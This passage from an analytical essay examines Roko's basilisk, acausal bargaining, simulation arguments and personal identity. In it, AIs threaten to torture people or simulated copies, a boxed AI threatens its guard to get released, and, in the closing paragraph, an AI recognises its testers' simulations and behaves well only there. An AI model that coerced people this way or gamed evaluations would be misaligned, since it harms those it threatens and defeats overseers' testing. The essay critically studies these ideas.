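If the AIs could bargain well enough to solve that problem, they could also agree to a deal in which the indifferent AIs make no threats and get something better in return. With the numbers used earlier, a policy of threats that raises the chance of helping from 10 to 50 percent gains an AI 15.5 for each person and leaves that person 504 worse off on average. An AI that cared about people as much as they care about themselves would give up far more than 15.5 per person to prevent this.

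The obvious danger of a deal like that is that an AI could threaten to torture people just to win concessions for stopping. The friendly AIs would do better to support a general rule against extortion and refuse concessions to any AI that broke it.

Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that rules of this kind matter more than separate deals between individual minds. He reasons that civilizations that can't observe each other may still be able to work out which norms most of them would accept, much as people in different countries can independently conclude that murder is wrong. He suggests that respect for others' boundaries may be one such norm. Critch had proved some theorems about when such cooperation is possible, and he wrote partly to reassure people. He believes that no powerful and dangerous idea about acausal trade survives clear thinking.

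A reader suggests in a comment on the post that some values might be widely shared too. Any creature much smaller than its surroundings probably has to learn about them, perhaps through something like pleasure and pain. If so, a preference for more happiness and less suffering could be common among very different beings.

The main objection is that superintelligences might agree not to torture one another but exclude anything too simple to take part in the bargaining, which could include humans. People similarly have rules against torturing one another, but they kill microbes with soap without hesitation and treat many animals badly.

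This is a reasonable worry about how powerful AIs might treat people, but it gives the basilisk little support. If people are too simple to take part in acausal bargaining, they are also too simple for an AI's policy to influence them in that way. An AI that ignores microbes doesn't threaten them either. The threat works only if people can follow an AI's reasoning well enough to respond to its real policy but not well enough for its norms to protect them. Such minds might exist, but it would be surprising if human minds were among them.

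Critch's view is speculative, since nobody has observed a norm among civilizations that can't communicate, so it would be unwise to rely on it for protection. But the hostile alliance is just as speculative, and it requires the AIs to cooperate very well on demanding help yet fail to agree that they would all be better off without threats.

### The rival's threat has the same weaknesses

A rival AI that punishes people for helping the basilisk faces the same time inconsistency, because punishing them won't undo their help. Being updateless wouldn't give it a reason to punish them either, since people can't see its policy any better than they can see the basilisk's.

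A critic who accepts that the basilisk would gain nothing by punishing doesn't need a rival to cancel its threat, and can't rely on one, because the rival's threat would be equally empty. The cancellation objection is useful only if some reply to the earlier objections works, and a reply that makes the basilisk's threat credible will usually make the rival's credible too.

This makes the objection a good answer to lingering doubt. Suppose a reader is 99.9 percent sure that such threats can't work, but worries about the remaining 0.1 percent. If they can work after all, threats from other AIs might work too, and she would have to consider those as well as the basilisk's. She shouldn't compare a world containing the basilisk with one containing no threats.

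The objection is also useful against AIs that punish people because they enjoy it, since an AI that developed a desire for revenge by accident could as easily want to punish helpers as non-helpers. The wish to exist doesn't make either target more likely, because the AI isn't punishing people in order to exist. The principle of indifference is most convincing in this case.

Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI is in a slightly better position. The people making the threat exist before the rogue AI does and can publish their commitment for it to read. The rogue AI would also be far better at predicting them than they are at predicting it. But if they built their own AI first, the rogue AI might never exist, and running thousands of simulations to punish copies of it would gain them nothing. Their AI would have to keep the commitment anyway, for the sake of possible worlds in which they had lost.

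This problem applies less to undoing the effects of blackmail. If a blackmailer had forced people to give it money or land, a Friendly AI might want to return these to their owners afterwards even if that discouraged no one, because it would be repairing a harm rather than carrying out a threat.

A person who refuses to give in to the basilisk can also refuse to give in to its rivals. She doesn't have to work out which AI is more likely to punish her, or avoid a job in AI research because a rival AI might punish her for taking it. If she has already given money to an AI project, she doesn't need to fear that she chose the wrong one.

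## Does the argument recover if you might already be in a simulation?

A defender of the basilisk can answer the objection that punishment comes too late by arguing that you might be one of the AI's simulated copies. If you are, the AI already exists, you are still making your decision, and the punishment is still ahead of you. This version borrows from Stuart Armstrong's boxed AI scenario.

### The AI in the box

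Armstrong's AI threatens to make several million copies of its guard, each starting in the situation he was in five minutes ago. Any copy that refuses to release the AI will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The AI then asks the guard how certain he is that he is outside the box. If it makes 5 million copies and he cannot tell himself apart from them, his chance of being the original seems to be 1 in 5,000,001.

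Elga describes a similar puzzle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender. His memories of growing up as Dr. Evil don't help, because the duplicate has them too.

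To show that the chances are equal, Elga describes researchers who duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al. If it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Whoever wakes up remembers being Al. If he trusted that memory, he would be sure the coin had landed heads, although he has learned nothing about the coin. He should still give heads a 10 percent chance, so "tails, and I'm the duplicate" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I'm Al".

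Now suppose the researchers wake both men however the coin lands. "Tails, and I'm the duplicate" is still nine times as likely as "heads, and I'm Al". The coin has a 90 percent chance of landing tails, so "tails, and I'm Al" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I'm Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and each man is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles like this one confuse uncertainty with risk. Someone who has no idea which of two people he is may not be justified in assigning a probability as exact as 50 percent.

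Even if Elga is right, the basilisk's situation differs from the boxed AI's. The boxed AI already exists when the guard decides whether to release it, and it wants to get out. Torturing copies of him after he refuses would gain it nothing, but it could commit to doing so beforehand and tell him. The guard's best response is probably to switch it off, because an AI that expects this has no reason to threaten him.

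The basilisk has nothing comparable to gain. If you are one of its copies and you give your savings to an AI laboratory, both the savings and the laboratory exist only inside its computer, so your donation can't make the basilisk arrive earlier. Only the original person could have done that, and she made her decision long ago. An updateless AI might punish copies as part of a policy meant to influence the originals, but that would work only if the originals could foresee the policy.

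If the reader may be a simulated copy, helping can be the right choice even under causal decision theory (CDT), because her choice now may determine whether the AI tortures her later. With the numbers from the two-move game, she should help if the chance that she is a copy facing this threat is above 1 percent.

### How likely is it that you are a copy?

The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argues that the chance of already being in a simulation is high. It describes a person asking whether she should do all she can to create an observer who will ask the same question and suffer horribly for answering no. She may herself be such an observer, created by someone who answered yes, in which case she will suffer if she answers no.

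The post compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, with about 7 billion people (the post's figure), of whom perhaps 1 in 10,000 ever consider this question. In the second, people or AIs who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all considering it. The fact that you are considering the question has a probability of 0.0001 under the first hypothesis and about 1 under the second, so it favors the second by a factor of 10,000.

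The result also depends on the prior, which is how likely the second hypothesis was before you considered this evidence. Suppose the prior was one in a million. The odds were then 1 to 999,999, and multiplying them by 10,000 makes them about 1 to 100, or a chance of about 1 percent.

| Prior chance that the world is full of these simulations | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 percent |
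| 1 in 10,000 | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 percent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 percent |

The post doesn't give a prior. Elga's principle can't provide one either, because it applies only to people who exist in the same world. If you knew that your world contained one original and a million copies, you would divide your belief equally among them, but the principle doesn't determine how likely such a world is. Elga calls it absurd to think that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living the life you seem to be living. Dr. Evil knows that his duplicate exists because he received a reliable message about it, but readers of the basilisk argument have received no such message.

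Thinking about the basilisk is equally strong evidence for hypotheses in which the simulations are harmless, so the factor of 10,000 applies to them too. The author concedes that the argument works for any hypothesis in which most observers have the same thoughts as you. An AI might fill the universe with people considering the basilisk because it was studying their reactions or planned to reward those who refused.

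A reader who has already refused has some further evidence about whether she is a simulated copy. Armstrong's copies suffer as soon as they refuse. Suppose the basilisk similarly began torturing 99 percent of its copies within a week of their refusal. A reader who initially put the chance that she was a copy at 1 percent, and who has had an ordinary week since refusing, should lower her estimate to about 0.01 percent. The AI might instead wait for decades, but then it would have to simulate decades of ordinary life for each copy first.

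### Two ways to count observers

The post relies on the self-sampling assumption, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers that actually exist, called the reference class. If the class is everyone alive, only 1 in 10,000 members consider the question in the ordinary world, compared with almost all members in the simulated one.

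But the assumption doesn't specify the class. If the class contains only people who consider the question, the evidence has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and the factor of 10,000 disappears. If the class includes animals, the evidence is even less likely in the ordinary world and the factor grows. It's hard to see why your chance of being in a simulation should depend on which class you choose.

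The main alternative, the self-indication assumption, avoids this problem. Under this assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers, weighted by how likely they are to exist (LessWrong wiki, *Self-Indication Assumption*). If a fair coin creates one observer on heads and two on tails, you are equally likely to be any of the three possible observers, so you should think the chance of tails is two-thirds.

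This assumption makes the simulation version more worrying, because the number of copies now matters. The post estimates that 700,000 people in the ordinary world consider the question. If the simulated world contains 7 trillion copies who do, the evidence favors that world by a factor of 10 million instead of 10,000. A prior of one in a million then gives a chance of about 91 percent. Imagining more copies would raise it further, so a big enough claim can outweigh almost any doubt, as with Pascal's mugger.

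However, the assumption also favors universes with more ordinary people. Suppose there are a million civilizations like ours, each with 700,000 people who consider the question. If one of the million produces an AI that makes 7 trillion copies, the copies outnumber the ordinary people by ten to one. If none does, there are no copies, so the answer still depends on how often AIs run simulations like these.

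Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. Suppose a coin toss determines whether one person or a million people are created. Under the self-indication assumption, anyone created should be almost certain that there are a million people, which many philosophers think is far too confident. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that the self-indication assumption is still the better of the two, and that we should consider accepting this consequence.

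The LessWrong post's author later doubted the calculation for another reason. Under either hypothesis there is exactly one observer "that is me", so perhaps the evidence favors neither. This would leave a prior of one in a million unchanged, but the same reasoning would give wrong answers in other cases. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin and puts a red wristband on one of its ten sleeping patients if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. A patient who wakes up with a red wristband should think tails is ten times as likely as heads, even though exactly one patient is her in either case.

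### Why would anyone run the simulations?

The prior in these calculations has to include the chance that someone would want to create people who think about the basilisk and torture those who refuse. Critics of the basilisk dispute that an AI would have a reason to do this. Thinking about the question may be evidence that such an AI exists, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to do anything. A person who worries that this might happen to her has to consider all AIs, including mad and spiteful ones. The basilisk argument makes the stronger claim that an AI with ordinary goals would have reason to do it.

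A high chance of being in some simulation wouldn't settle this either. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations like ours survive to become technologically mature, almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He thinks it sensible to give the three roughly equal probabilities. But he has in mind simulations of whole histories, which people might run out of curiosity, and most of their inhabitants never hear of the basilisk.

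Bostrom also considers simulations of a single mind, with everyone else present only in outline. Since about 100 billion people have ever lived, he estimates that most simulated people would be in such simulations only if there were more than about 100 billion of them for each full history. The threshold is lower for readers of the basilisk argument. By the LessWrong post's estimate, each full history contains 700,000 people who consider the question, so 700,000 single-mind simulations per full history would match that number.

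Computing power wouldn't stop the AI from running these simulations. If most of the computing goes into simulating brains, as Bostrom expects, simulating 700,000 minds would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the power needed to simulate a full history. The AI would also need a reason to do it. It might simulate people to predict them, as Roko suggested, but by then it could look up what the originals had done. If it simulated them out of historical curiosity, it would have no reason to torture anyone.

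Bostrom concludes that even if we are in a simulation, we shouldn't "go crazy" or stop planning for tomorrow. Ordinary study of the world we see is still the best way to learn how the simulators set it up, and nothing we see suggests that they punish people for failing to fund AI research.

### Would a copy of you be you?

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that the threat is meaningless unless you identify with your copies. That is fair when the AI makes the copy later, but it doesn't work if you may already be the copy, because a copy will feel the torture even though she may be right that she isn't the original person.

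Whether you should fear for a copy of yourself made later depends on a long-disputed question about personal identity. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit discusses a machine that scans your body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others think the machine kills you and the person on Mars is someone else.

Parfit thought we worry too much about which of these is true. He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character. He called this Relation R. In one of his cases, a newer scanner leaves you alive, and you meet your replica just as you learn you are about to die. The replica promises to look after your children and finish your book. Parfit (1987) says your prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival". By the same reasoning, it would be about as bad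 for you if an AI tortured your replica as if it tortured you.

Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, gives one argument for and one against the view that a copy of your mind in a computer would be you. Suppose a scanner copies your brain into a computer and leaves you unharmed. Most people would say that you are still the original person and the copy is someone else. It would be odd if the copy became you just because the scanner had destroyed your brain. But suppose doctors replace your brain with electronic parts, 1 percent at a time, while you carry on as normal. You seem to survive each step, and it would be equally odd if doing it faster killed you.

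| View of a simulated copy | Reason to fear for a copy made later | Reason to fear that you are a copy now |
|---|---|---|
| It is you | As much as for yourself | Yes, if such copies are likely |
| It isn't you, but Relation R is what matters | About as much as for yourself | Yes, if such copies are likely |
| It is someone else | As much as for another person | Yes, if such copies are likely |
| It can't be conscious | None | None |

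Only the last view removes both fears. Bostrom's argument assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. If computers can't be conscious, a simulated person feels nothing, and you can tell you aren't one because you feel things. Many philosophers share Bostrom's assumption, but nobody has proved it, so this is another reason for doubt but not a guarantee.

### Could an AI rebuild someone from records?

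For someone who died before the AI arrived, a copy also has to be accurate enough to count as that person. Chalmers treats rebuilding a person from a stored brain scan as similar to ordinary uploading with a delay. Most people leave no scan, so the AI would have to work from their writing, photographs and recordings.

The text a person leaves behind holds far less data than their brain. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to record at one byte each. Someone who typed a million words a year for 60 years would leave about 360 megabytes of text, nearly 300,000 times less. The comparison is crude, since much of the brain's detail may not matter and an AI could infer some of it from knowing how people in general work. But many different minds could have written the same text, and the AI would have no way to find out which one did.

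The AI could still make someone who resembled the dead person. Whether she should have cared about this imitation depends partly on how it came to resemble her. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define Relation R as psychological continuity "with the right kind of cause". Parfit thought an unusual cause mattered little, just as artificial eyes would be fine if they let you see. An objection in notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that causes can matter. For example, you may care whether someone says something kind out of love or only to spare your feelings. A memory that the AI guessed doesn't come from anything the dead person experienced, even if the guess is right.

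A person who accepts this reply has little reason to fear for a copy built from her records. Someone who agrees with Parfit might care about a rough copy in proportion to how much of her it preserves. That reduces the threat but doesn't remove it, since an AI could compensate by making the punishment worse.

These gaps in the records don't prove that you aren't a copy now. If you were a badly made copy, you would have no original to compare yourself with, so you wouldn't notice that half your childhood was invented. But the less of you that came from a real person, the stranger the punishment becomes. If the AI made up most of you, it would be punishing you for not helping to build it, which you never had a chance to do.

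RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong users have tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. Chalmers, by contrast, would like to be reconstructed, but he warns that our successors may not want to reconstruct everyone, or even everyone who left records. He considers leaving money in a bank account to pay them, but doubts that it would still be worth anything. If even someone who wants to be reconstructed can't count on it, an ordinary reader has little reason to erase her records to prevent it.

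### Could the AI be in a simulation too?

An AI deciding whether to punish people may, like them, be unsure whether it is in a simulation. Bostrom points out that simulated civilizations could run simulations of their own, so even beings who aren't simulated couldn't be sure of that. All of them would have to consider that someone might reward or punish them for how they behave. This would give them a reason to treat others well, and knowing that others had the same reason would strengthen their own, which Bostrom calls "a truly virtuous circle".

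AIs in a chain might also each punish people for fear of the next AI. The chain breaks down if the last AI knows it is the last, but if none of them can know this, even the last might punish people out of fear. In a comment on the LessWrong post, its author gives this as the reason an AI might adopt the basilisk's strategy.

This fills a gap in the idea of a chain, but it doesn't explain why the AIs would fear punishment for leniency in particular. They could just as well fear punishment for cruelty, or for something arbitrary, such as failing to teach simulated people the trumpet. Any of these fears might sustain itself once every AI had it, but an AI that starts with none of them has no reason to choose the fear of being punished for leniency.

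A simulator seems more likely to watch for cruelty. People who build a powerful AI have good reason to test it in a realistic artificial world before releasing it, and they would probably scrap one that tortured the inhabitants. How much this possibility would restrain the AI depends on what it expects to gain from punishing.

Suppose an AI gets nothing if it fails such a test. In the two-move game, an AI with no desire for revenge has no reason to punish even if it is certain its world is real. An AI that enjoys revenge gets 61 by punishing and 60 by not punishing, so a chance of more than about 1.6 percent that it is being tested would be enough to stop it. An updateless AI that expected threats to raise the share of people who help from 10 to 50 percent would average 79.5 with the threats and 64 without them. It would need to put the chance of a test at nearly 20 percent before it gave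 them up.

An AI might also not care what happens to it in a simulation. If it wants only real paperclips, it loses nothing it values when the testers switch off a simulated factory. It would worry about failing only if failure stopped the testers from releasing the real version, or if they had promised it something outside the simulation for passing. An AI much more intelligent than its testers might also learn to recognize their simulations and behave well only there.
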